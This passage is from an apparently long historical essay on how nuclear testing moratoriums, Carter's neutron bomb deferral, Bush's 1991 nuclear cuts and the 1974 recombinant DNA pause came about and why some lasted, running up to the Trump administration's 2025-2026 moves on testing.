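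Testing at Semipalatinsk had stopped 22 months before Nazarbayev signed his decree, so the restraint did not begin with him. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk had led to no limits on germ weapons, but ten years later a gas leak with no confirmed deaths set off a mass movement. The same party still governed in 1989 and could legally have ordered the tests, but by then people could speak and organise.

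### One French president stops and the next resumes

On 8 April 1992 Pierre Bérégovoy, the new French prime minister, told parliament that France would suspend nuclear testing for the rest of the year. President Mitterrand had made the decision without a parliamentary vote. Mitterrand's Socialist Party had just done badly in regional elections in which the Greens had done well, and Russia had already stopped testing. French weapons designers still wanted to finish work on a new submarine warhead and gather data for computer simulations. The centre-right parties that won the National Assembly in March 1993 were more inclined to test, but Mitterrand kept renewing the suspension. In May 1994 he predicted that his successors would not resume testing.

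Jacques Chirac resumed French nuclear testing within four months of taking office. On 13 June 1995 he announced eight more tests, after which France would sign a permanent ban. He did not ask parliament, and polls found that most French people opposed the tests. After the first explosion, in September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport. Australians and New Zealanders boycotted French wine, and in December the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the testing. France carried out six of the eight tests, and on 29 January 1996 Chirac announced that French testing had ended permanently.

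Chirac had said from the beginning that this would be the last series, so protest does not explain the decision to stop, though it may explain why France conducted two fewer tests than planned and finished some months early. He also made this halt much harder to undo than Mitterrand's. France ratified the new test ban treaty in April 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site, so a later president who wanted to resume testing would have to break a commitment to other states and find a new site.

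### Congress stops an unwilling president

By the summer of 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and both Russia and France had stopped testing. President George H. W. Bush offered a limit of his own in July: the United States would test only for safety and reliability, and no more than six times a year. Congress wanted more. On 3 August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader. In its final form the amendment had these terms:

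- The United States would carry out no tests before 1 July 1993, a halt of nine months.
- From then until 30 September 1996 it could carry out at most 15, and no more than five in any yearly period. Nearly all of them had to serve weapon safety. One a year could check reliability and one a year could be British, within the same total.
- Before each period the president had to send Congress a plan, which Congress had 90 days to reject.
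- After 30 September 1996 it could not test at all, unless another country tested after that date.

The final votes were closer, at 55 to 40 in the Senate and 224 to 151 in the House. Both fell short of two-thirds, so a veto by Bush would have had a good chance of standing. But the sponsors had attached the amendment to the Energy Department's funding bill, which also included money for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, Bush's home state. The presidential election was a month away. Bush signed the bill on 2 October but called the testing provision "highly objectionable".

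Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, credits Bush with issuing the moratorium, as many short histories do, but this omits that Congress wanted it. The last American test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, the day before the House's final vote on the moratorium legislation.

The amendment also stopped British testing. Britain's Conservative government wanted to continue, but the country had used the American site in Nevada since 1962 and had no other.

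The US testing halt of 1992 shows that restraint does not require authority to be concentrated in one body. President George H. W. Bush, the only person who could have ordered the halt alone, opposed it, and several hundred legislators imposed it on him. Circumstances helped them a good deal. The Cold War was over, the United States had already conducted 1,054 tests, and Gorbachev, Yeltsin and Mitterrand had suspended their countries' testing, which removed the objection that rivals would gain an advantage by continuing to test. Congress had refused to impose a halt in the 1980s, when rivals were still testing or had only just stopped.

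The law allowed Bill Clinton to conduct 15 tests, and in the spring of 1993 his advisers were working on a plan to use them, which the weapons laboratories supported. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, opposed the plan after questioning the laboratories' experts. On 3 July Clinton instead extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, as long as no other country tested first. When China tested three months later, Clinton ordered preparations for a test but never carried one out, and he extended the moratorium twice more. In August 1995 he decided to seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, had concluded that very small tests would add little to confidence in the weapons.

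In October 1992 the law made a halt to testing the default. Testing had previously continued if the president did nothing, but after that a president who wanted to test had to send Congress a plan and defend it.

### A treaty that 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was meant to make the halts permanent. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and Clinton was the first to sign it, two weeks later. It bans all nuclear explosions, of any size, anywhere. But it comes into force only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Several governments insisted on this rule so that the treaty could not take effect without India.

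Each of those 44 states can therefore block the treaty from entering into force. If each were 95 per cent likely to ratify, and each decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 per cent. Nine of them are blocking it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's monitoring stations operate anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

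The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Ratification needed 67 votes, and the treaty got 48, with 51 against and one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans voted for it. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to hold hearings on it for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, the Republican leadership checked that it had the votes to defeat the treaty and held one within two weeks. Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for the same, but the Senate's rules let a few opponents insist on voting. The treaty's critics repeated arguments Edward Teller had made in the 1950s, that other countries could hide small tests and that American weapons might one day need testing. Polls at the time found that a large majority of the public supported a ban.

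In 1999, the Senate rejected a treaty that would have made permanent the testing moratorium it had approved 68 to 26 in 1992. Party control had changed in between, and the treaty needed a two-thirds vote, whereas the 1992 amendment had needed only a simple majority and a president who did not want to fight it.

Russia's parliament ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. On 5 October 2023, Vladimir Putin said that Russia could revoke its ratification to match the United States. Two weeks later the lower house passed a bill to do so without a vote against, the upper house did the same, and Putin signed it in November. Although parliament held the formal power, in Tsebelis's terms it was an absorbed veto player, and the decision was really Putin's. A treaty constrains a leader domestically only if someone in the country can block the leader's decision. Russia remained a signatory,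 and Putin's government said it would not test unless the United States did.

### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 Donald Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" immediately. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, carries out nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion, so Trump might have meant missile tests, which the United States already conducts regularly. Gândul's *Mesaj de forță înaintea summitului trilateral din Shenzhen* reports that the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile while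 Trump was flying to China in November 2026, and said it had scheduled the launch years earlier.

The Energy Department also already runs subcritical experiments, which squeeze plutonium with explosives but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Trump's officials did not agree on what he meant. Vice President JD Vance said that an arsenal sometimes needs testing to make sure it works, and added that the American one does. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called "resuming testing" a responsible step. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Fox News that the tests would cover the other parts of a weapon and were "not nuclear explosions". A year later, the Moscow newspaper Moskovskij Komsomolets reported that Trump had said Russia and China were testing without talking about it, and that North Korea and Pakistan were testing too. He said he did not want the United States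 to be the only country that did not test. North Korea's last known test was in 2017 and Pakistan's was in 1998.

If "equal" means doing what rivals do, what the order calls for depends on what rivals are doing in secret. The United States says that China carried out a small nuclear test at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020, which China denies. In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a military conference in Omaha that suspected covert Chinese testing justified preparations to resume explosive testing. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that he described testing and arms control as "mutually reinforcing". Wright had ruled out nuclear explosions nine months earlier, so either the policy had changed or his description of it had been incomplete.

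The government's next explosion in Nevada, on 30 September 2026, used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the test site. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, wanted to learn how to detect a "decoupled" test, in which a bomb goes off inside a large underground chamber that muffles the shock. Teller described this method in 1958, and NNSA (2026) says China used it in 2020. The agency presented the experiment as a sign of American strength, but better detection would be at least as useful for enforcing a test ban as for finding a reason to leave one.

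According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, Russia's Foreign Ministry replied on 24 September that American statements about preparing for tests were especially alarming and threatened the existing moratorium. The ministry added that Russia was still observing its own moratorium. On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia would respond in proportion if the United States tested. He said it was too optimistic to rule out a return to testing and complained that Washington had offered no proof of its accusations.

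Four days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired in February, and Trump wanted a new one that included China. With far fewer warheads, China had little reason to accept limits. It has more than 600, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In a four-point declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They did not mention testing. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'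 from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to the state broadcaster RT.

All three governments say they are observing a moratorium or have not yet broken one. Their leaders could have repeated that without legislative approval, but did not.

### What an American president can do alone

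No statute now forbids the president from ordering an underground test. The ban in the 1992 law took effect on 30 September 1996 and lasted only until another country tested, which India and Pakistan both did in May 1998. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department explode weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, so the decision is legally the president's.

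Treaties limit a president's freedom to resume nuclear testing. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty permits only underground tests, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty with Moscow caps those at 150 kilotons. The United States has also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and international law is usually read as obliging signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose. A president could end that obligation by announcing that the country will never ratify the treaty. A president could probably also withdraw from the two older treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

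Money is the firmer limit. The NNSA has estimated that it could carry out a simple explosion in six to ten months if the president waived most of the usual procedures, and one with full instruments in two to three years. It could probably pay for a single crude test out of existing funds, but a series would need new money from Congress, which could refuse. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026), and they could also attach a ban to a spending bill, as Hatfield and his allies did. Trump could veto the bill, and his decision would depend, as Bush's did, on what else was in it.

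### What has held the moratorium

The law explains how the American moratorium began but not why it has lasted, because since 1998 it has not prevented a president from testing. Practical obstacles explain little more. A test would be expensive, and Las Vegas, about 65 miles from the site, has more than twice as many people as in 1992, but a determined president could test anyway.

Simulation matters more because it removes the best reason to test. Since the 1990s the Energy Department has studied its weapons with supercomputers, powerful lasers, X-ray machines and subcritical experiments. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on whether the arsenal needs an explosive test, and so far they have said it does not.

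Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, disputes that this is enough. On 18 November 2026 he argued that old tests also showed which radios, vehicles and hospital machines would survive a nuclear pulse, and that today's models of such damage describe transistors thousands of times larger than those in a phone. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (2026) presents his case with approval. Luckey sells electronics to the armed forces, and his history is imprecise, since the rows of household goods were mostly part of the open-air tests of the 1950s. His narrower point about old models could be right, but it is a weak argument for ending the moratorium because the danger he describes comes from a weapon exploding in space, where the 1963 treaty bans tests.

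The United States also gains from other countries' restraint. It has carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, while China has carried out about 45. The experts Losey interviewed said that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and have a chance to catch up. James Killian's scientists told Eisenhower much the same in 1958. This incentive remains when presidents change, which may be why presidents who agreed on little else kept the halt. George W. Bush opposed the comprehensive treaty but did not test. In 2020, officials in Trump's first administration discussed a quick test to pressure Russia and China, but did not carry one out.

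The effect of habit on the US moratorium is harder to measure. Presidents could have used China's tests in the 1990s, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and North Korea's six tests to justify resuming US testing, but each time they declined. After more than thirty years, the burden of justification falls on anyone who wants to test.

Of these, the lack of a technical need and the wish to keep rivals from testing have probably contributed most to the halt. Congress made the halt the default at a time when the president would not have. Since 1998, presidential choice has been the last safeguard against testing, and Trump was the first president to publicly order an end to that restraint. By November 2026, no legislature or court had blocked the order, but the United States had still not exploded a weapon, partly because officials interpreted the order differently and partly because the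 test site, last used for a nuclear explosion in 1992, takes time to prepare.

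## Carter's neutron bomb decision and Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts

Jimmy Carter and George H. W. Bush each tried to restrain nuclear weapons themselves, rather than nuclear testing, without asking Congress to vote. In April 1978 Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, but his successor, Ronald Reagan, ordered it 40 months later. In September 1991 Bush ordered the destruction of all the Army's nuclear weapons, and the Army still has none.

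### A warhead for killing tank crews

The neutron bomb, or enhanced-radiation warhead, is a small hydrogen bomb designed to release more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast and heat. A tank's armour shields its crew from blast and heat, but neutrons pass through it, so the weapon could kill crews well beyond the area it wrecked. It also left little fallout. The physicist Samuel Cohen worked out the idea in 1958, and the United States tested it in 1962, but the Pentagon showed little interest in it for years.

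Interest revived because the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, which relied on nuclear weapons to stop them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), the Army's Lance missile could carry a one-kiloton warhead 75 miles, and its eight-inch guns could fire a one-kiloton shell just over 20 miles. Many of these warheads would have exploded in West Germany. The threat to use them was hard to believe because it meant devastating a country NATO was defending, and the Pentagon thought a less destructive warhead would make the threat more credible. In 1976 it asked for neutron versions of both weapons, and President Gerald Ford approved the request.

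Critics thought that leaders would be more willing to use a less destructive weapon, and that a small nuclear exchange could grow into an unlimited one. Supporters agreed that the warhead would be easier to use but expected this to deter an attack.

Carter had been president for less than five months when he learned of the programme from the Washington Post, which reported on 6 June 1977 that the budget contained a "neutron killer warhead". Protests followed in Western Europe, some with Soviet backing. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, later said that without the Post's reporting the United States would have deployed the warheads and nobody would have noticed.

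### Who would take the blame

Congress left the decision to Carter. That summer it approved funding for the warhead on the condition that he certify production was in the national interest, after which Congress would have 45 days to block him. In September, Theodore Weiss, a New York Democrat, tried and failed to remove the funding.

Carter wanted European governments to promise publicly to accept the weapon before he produced it, but they wanted him to decide first. One West German official told the Washington Post that Bonn would not "make political fools of ourselves" by inviting deployment before Carter had decided. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt favoured the warhead in private, but he would not let West Germany be the only country on the continent to take it, so Britain's agreement did not meet his condition. By mid-March 1978 the Dutch parliament had come out against deployment in the Netherlands,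 according to The Press' *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978).

Carter's advisers were trying to trade the warhead for a Soviet concession. In November 1977 he accepted a proposal to give it up if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. At the meeting that produced this idea, Brown said that neutron weapons were militarily "not that important". Most of the discussion was about how to avoid appearing to yield to Soviet propaganda.

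By March 1978 diplomats had reached a compromise in which the United States would produce the warhead and several allies would tacitly accept it. NATO's council was to announce this on 20 March, but Carter cancelled the meeting because he thought the allies' assurances too vague. On a fishing trip in Georgia, he decided not to produce the weapon. The decision reportedly stunned his senior advisers. Brown, Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, warned him that it would damage American credibility.

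James Schlesinger, Carter's former energy secretary, said in 1984 that Carter had made his neutron bomb decision "against the advice of everybody", including Paul Warnke, his arms control negotiator. Schlesinger had lost faith in Carter by then, but the other accounts agree with him on this point. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, flew to Washington on 4 April 1978 to argue for production and found that Carter had tentatively decided against it, the Oregon Daily Emerald reported the next day in *Carter halts neutron bomb* (1978).

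Brzezinski could not change Carter's mind, but he persuaded him to defer the weapon rather than cancel it. In a memorandum of 24 March he argued that cancelling it without a concession from Moscow would look like giving way to pressure. In his announcement of 7 April, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (Carter, 1978), Carter made the final decision depend partly on Soviet restraint. He also ordered the Pentagon to go on modernising the Lance warhead and the eight-inch gun, "leaving open the option of installing the enhanced radiation elements".

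### Why Carter did it, and what he kept

Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, uses declassified papers to dispute historians' frequent explanation that Carter decided on moral grounds. In July 1977 Carter had said publicly that the neutron bomb was no more wicked than other nuclear weapons. Viola argues that Carter came to think the risk of escalation outweighed the warhead's value as a deterrent. Viola also rejects the other common explanation, European resistance, but some of his own evidence supports it. In August 1978 Carter told Brzezinski that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it. He would hardly have made that offer if he had been convinced that the weapon was dangerous. He probably had enough doubts about its value that he was unwilling to take the blame for it alone.

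The deferral may also have stopped less of the work than it appeared to. Viola claims that the United States began making the warhead's components in 1978 and held back only from assembling them. His most striking evidence is that Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, in March 1980 that "we are still building the neutron bomb", though Carter had reason to reassure Strauss, a conservative running for chancellor. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the new warheads could take a "special component", but that the government would not build it without a further decision. On either account, Carter's successor would have had very little left to do to complete the weapon.

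### What the deferral cost

Schmidt had privately persuaded his cabinet to support the weapon and felt that the Americans had gone back on a bargain. Ford attacked the decision, and Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with influence on defence, called it a bad mistake. A Paris newspaper ran the headline "Carter gives in to Brezhnev", according to *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an episode of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

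Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Soviet Union would not produce neutron bombs either, and proposed a joint ban. Carter pointed out that the Soviet pledge gave up nothing, since nobody was threatening the Soviet Union with massed tanks. The Soviet news agency Tass had already dismissed the deferral as a tactic, and the Soviet Union continued to deploy the SS-20. Six months after the announcement, The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait* described everyone as still waiting for Carter either to abandon the weapon or to reverse the deferral.

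David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, later said that without the neutron bomb "fiasco" the United States would have had less need to respond to the SS-20s. In December 1979 NATO agreed to station 572 new American missiles in Europe, all with much longer ranges than Lance. If Aaron is right, holding back one nuclear weapon helped bring about the deployment of others. But the deferral was not the only cause, since Schmidt had complained publicly about Soviet missiles of this kind in October 1977, when Carter still seemed likely to produce the neutron bomb.

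In August 1981, seven months after taking office, Ronald Reagan ordered production of the neutron warheads without asking the Europeans for anything, and kept the warheads in storage in the United States. Schmidt endorsed the decision. Because Reagan did not need allied territory, he avoided the veto that Carter had given the allies by asking for their consent. Carter's deferral failed to prevent production, but the warheads never went to Europe, and the political resistance that had troubled him outlasted his presidency.

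### Three weeks in September 1991

By 1991 the tank armies that the neutron bomb was meant to stop were leaving Eastern Europe. In 1990 Bush had cancelled plans to replace the older warheads on Lance missiles and artillery shells. Both sides still had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty covered.

In August 1991 Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They included Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister who had blocked disclosures about germ weapons the year before. The plotters cut Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the nuclear forces, for three days. The coup collapsed, but the Soviet republics were breaking away, and several had nuclear warheads on their territory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, Bush began discussing with Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, how to use the opportunity. They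 wanted fast action on the weapons they thought most dangerous in a disintegrating country, such as nuclear artillery shells, which are small and numerous.

On 5 September Bush asked his national security team for proposals. A small group in the White House and the Pentagon produced them in about three weeks. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in his memoirs that he had already proposed scrapping nuclear artillery, and that the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had blocked it. Bush's request removed that obstacle.

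Allied governments learned of the plan on the day of the speech. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, a National Defense University case study by the former arms control official Susan Koch, describes letters that reached selected leaders as their offices opened on 27 September, followed by telephone calls from Bush. Koch notes that Bush asked for reactions but that it was too late for detailed consultation. Bush's call with Gorbachev began at 9:22 that morning. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), Gorbachev said he had received Bush's letter and had already discussed it with colleagues from his defence and foreign ministries.

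Bush avoided Carter's mistake of asking allies to share responsibility for an unpopular step. He could safely act without asking because his cuts were popular. A Lance missile fired from West Germany would have landed in Germany, and few Germans wanted to keep the missiles. Bush also left American air-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe, which allied governments valued as a sign of commitment.

### The cuts and the answers

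Bush spoke on television that evening. Gorbachev responded with his own promises on 5 October. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin confirmed those promises on Russia's behalf and extended them.

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991, and Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles | Destroy all, about 2,150 | Destroy all, by 2000 |
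| Nuclear mines | None left | Destroy all, by 1998 |
| Short-range naval weapons | Take off ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft; destroy many, store the rest | Take off ships, submarines and naval aircraft; destroy a third, by 1995 |
| Warheads for anti-aircraft missiles | None left | Withdraw all; destroy half, by 1996 |
| Bombs for short-range aircraft | Keep | Destroy half |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
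| Intercontinental missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert |

The Soviet deadlines come from a paper that Gorbachev gave Bush on 29 October. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev preserved it, and the National Security Archive published it in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991). In the paper, the Soviet side pointed out that it was doing more than the United States. It also promised to cut its armed forces by 700,000 people and to keep 5,000 long-range warheads instead of the 6,000 that the new arms treaty allowed. Gorbachev needed and obtained the approval of the State Council, on which the leaders of the republics sat.

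Bush's 1991 orders did not depend on Soviet reciprocity. Koch says only the package's proposals for talks and a formal agreement required it. NTI, a Washington research group, says the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service, and calls these the deepest nuclear reductions to date.

Bush's move resembled the unilateral steps in Osgood's theory, but it was far larger than Osgood recommended, and other causes were at work. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. In the terms of Grace's arms race game, Gorbachev already preferred to hold back if the other side did, so he needed little persuading. The outcome was worse in Korea. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from the South by the end of 1991, and the two Koreas then signed a declaration renouncing such weapons, but North Korea broke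 it.

### What speed gained and what it cost

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, the treaty limiting their long-range weapons, on 31 July 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. It took effect only in December 1994, partly because the Soviet Union had split into several nuclear-armed states. A treaty on short-range warheads would probably have taken longer, because inspectors can count missile silos from satellites but have to enter storage bunkers to count artillery shells, and neither side had ever allowed that.

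The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush spoke. His offer gave Moscow a reason to collect its short-range warheads, and by May 1992 it had moved them all to Russia from the other republics, which proved easier than destroying them. Negotiators could not have achieved anything in that time. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's promises would remove almost three-quarters of Moscow's short-range warheads, but it doubted that he could carry them out.

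The part of Bush's package that did need a treaty failed. He proposed that both sides give up long-range land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and in January 1993 he and Yeltsin signed START II, which would have required this. The two legislatures took years to approve the treaty, Russia attached conditions, and it never came into force.

The promises of 1991 and 1992, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, included no inspections, exchange of figures or procedure for complaints. Russian officials later said that they had cut their short-range arsenal by three-quarters, but no foreign government could verify this. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill and not obligations, which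 was legally correct. Western analysts believe that Russia has since given its Iskander short-range missile a nuclear warhead, which would contradict Gorbachev's promise to eliminate this kind of weapon. In 2023 Putin said that Russia had sent short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus, from which Moscow had withdrawn them in 1992.

In 2017 Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted a Congressional Research Service estimate that Russia had between 1,000 and 6,000 warheads, against about 760 American ones. The low end is a small fraction of what Russia inherited, so Russia must have removed most of its weapons, but without inspections American planners had to allow for the high end.

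### The cruise missile that came back

The naval weapons that Bush brought ashore included a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The Navy put it in storage, so a president could have sent it back to sea, but none did. The Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire it. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced it would build a replacement. Its reasons included Russia's larger short-range arsenal, and it offered to reconsider if Russia reduced that arsenal.

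The Biden administration cancelled the replacement missile in 2022. Several senior officers, including General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress they disagreed. Congress voted $45 million for the missile and its warhead that December, and a year later it passed a law requiring the Pentagon to run the programme and have the missile ready for use by September 2034. Biden signed both measures as parts of much larger bills, just as Bush had signed the test moratorium in 1992, although this time Congress was forcing a reluctant president to build a weapon.

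Trump and Congress have both supported the missile. The budget law of July 2025 provided $2 billion for it and $400 million for its warhead. That December, Trump announced a new class of battleship that would carry the missile, although Bush had taken nuclear weapons off surface ships and Bill Clinton's administration had given up the ability to put them back. In 2026 it was still in development, and the 2034 deadline remained in force.

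### Why the 1991 cuts lasted longer

The Soviet responses explain part of the difference. Brezhnev answered Carter by giving up something he did not want and kept deploying the missile that worried Europe, so Reagan could argue that restraint had gained nothing. Gorbachev matched Bush within eight days. But Gorbachev's response also had much to do with the Soviet collapse, which removed the reason for having the weapons. If Soviet tank divisions had still been in East Germany, a later president might well have wanted the artillery shells back, whatever Gorbachev had promised.

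Military support also helped Bush's cuts last. Carter had overruled his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs, so Reagan inherited their unfulfilled request. The officers who carried out Bush's order largely agreed with it. Nuclear artillery had tied up soldiers and guns for a war that was no longer likely, and the Navy's nuclear weapons caused trouble in foreign ports. New Zealand had refused since the mid-1980s to admit ships that might carry them. By 2022 the cruise missile had more support among officers, and Biden's decision to cancel it lasted only a few months.

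Carter was a Democrat whom Republicans already accused of weakness on defence, and he had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, so reversing his decisions suited the Republicans who succeeded him. Bush was a Republican, so his own party had little reason to attack his cuts, and the Democrats who controlled Congress had wanted deeper ones. When Clinton took office, neither party wanted to undo the cuts. The cruise missile, which Democrats retired and Republicans revived, fits the same pattern, but a handful of American cases can't show how general it is.

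In the early years, the cuts depended less on physical destruction than one might expect. The Energy Department did not dismantle the last nuclear artillery shell, a neutron weapon of the kind Reagan had ordered, until 2003. Until then, Clinton or George W. Bush could have stopped the work and kept the remaining shells, but neither had a reason to. The stored cruise missiles were even easier to bring back, but they stayed in storage for almost twenty years.

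Destroying weapons made a president's restraint harder to reverse when a later administration wanted them back. Reagan could start neutron bomb production with a single order because Carter had kept the designs, the budget line and warheads built to take the neutron parts. By the time Trump's administration asked for a sea-launched missile in 2018, the old ones were gone, and the new one is not planned to be ready until 2034. Until then, its supporters need new money from Congress almost every year, and a president who opposes it can try to cancel it, as Biden did without success. If the old missiles had still been in storage, Trump could have sent them to sea in 2018 before any opponent had a chance to act.

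## Pauses in biology research: scientists in 1974, the White House in 2014 and 2025

In July 1974, eleven American biologists called for a halt to certain genetic experiments. Unlike Bush, whose officers had to carry out his orders in 1991, they could only ask, and many of the people they asked were their competitors. Biologists still observed the halt for seven months. The White House paused research on dangerous pathogens in 2014 and again in 2025 by withholding federal money.

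### A request from eleven biologists

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment.

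The technique soon became much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined genes using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. Most attendees voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and a narrower majority voted to publish the letter. The Academy turned to Berg, whose group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the following April.

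Berg, Boyer, Cohen, James Watson and seven others published their own letter in Science and Nature in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them:

- putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into bacteria that did not naturally carry them;
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

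They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. They proposed an international meeting for early 1975, so scientists could expect the halt to be reviewed within months.

The evidence that scientists complied with the 1974 request is mostly that no breach has come to light. No one inspected the laboratories, but the field was small, and scientists knew what their rivals were working on. The halt was also narrower than is often thought. Researchers could still clone DNA from frogs and fruit flies, though the letter urged caution with animal DNA. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which later earned their universities more than $200 million.

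Some people could do more than persuade others to pause. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to stop. Cohen, who supplied a plasmid that many laboratories wanted, later recalled sending it only to colleagues who agreed not to use it for hazardous experiments.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

In February 1975 about 140 scientists from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most wanted to get back to work, but nobody had data on how dangerous the experiments were. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt. The organisers proposed matching the precautions to a rough estimate of the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and low-pressure rooms. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also urged his colleagues to breed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

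On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if their bacteria made someone ill. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and nearly everyone voted for it the next morning. It allowed most work to resume under containment but kept a few experiments off limits, including those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful.

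NIH's advisory committee met the day after the conference ended, but NIH did not issue its guidelines until June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and barred some experiments. Scientists had followed the 1974 request out of caution and concern for their reputations, but a laboratory that broke the 1976 guidelines could also lose its grants.

Those guidelines were amended many times and were still in force half a century later. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. According to its table of changes, the new policy would also be a condition of funding and apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

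### Why it worked, and who was missing

In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do this work, nearly all of them in universities or public institutes, and a handful of government agencies funded most of it. A scientist who held back for seven months lost little if rivals did too. Berg later said that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that many biologists work for companies.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had invited journalists and a few lawyers, but no one to represent laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, although both worried the public.

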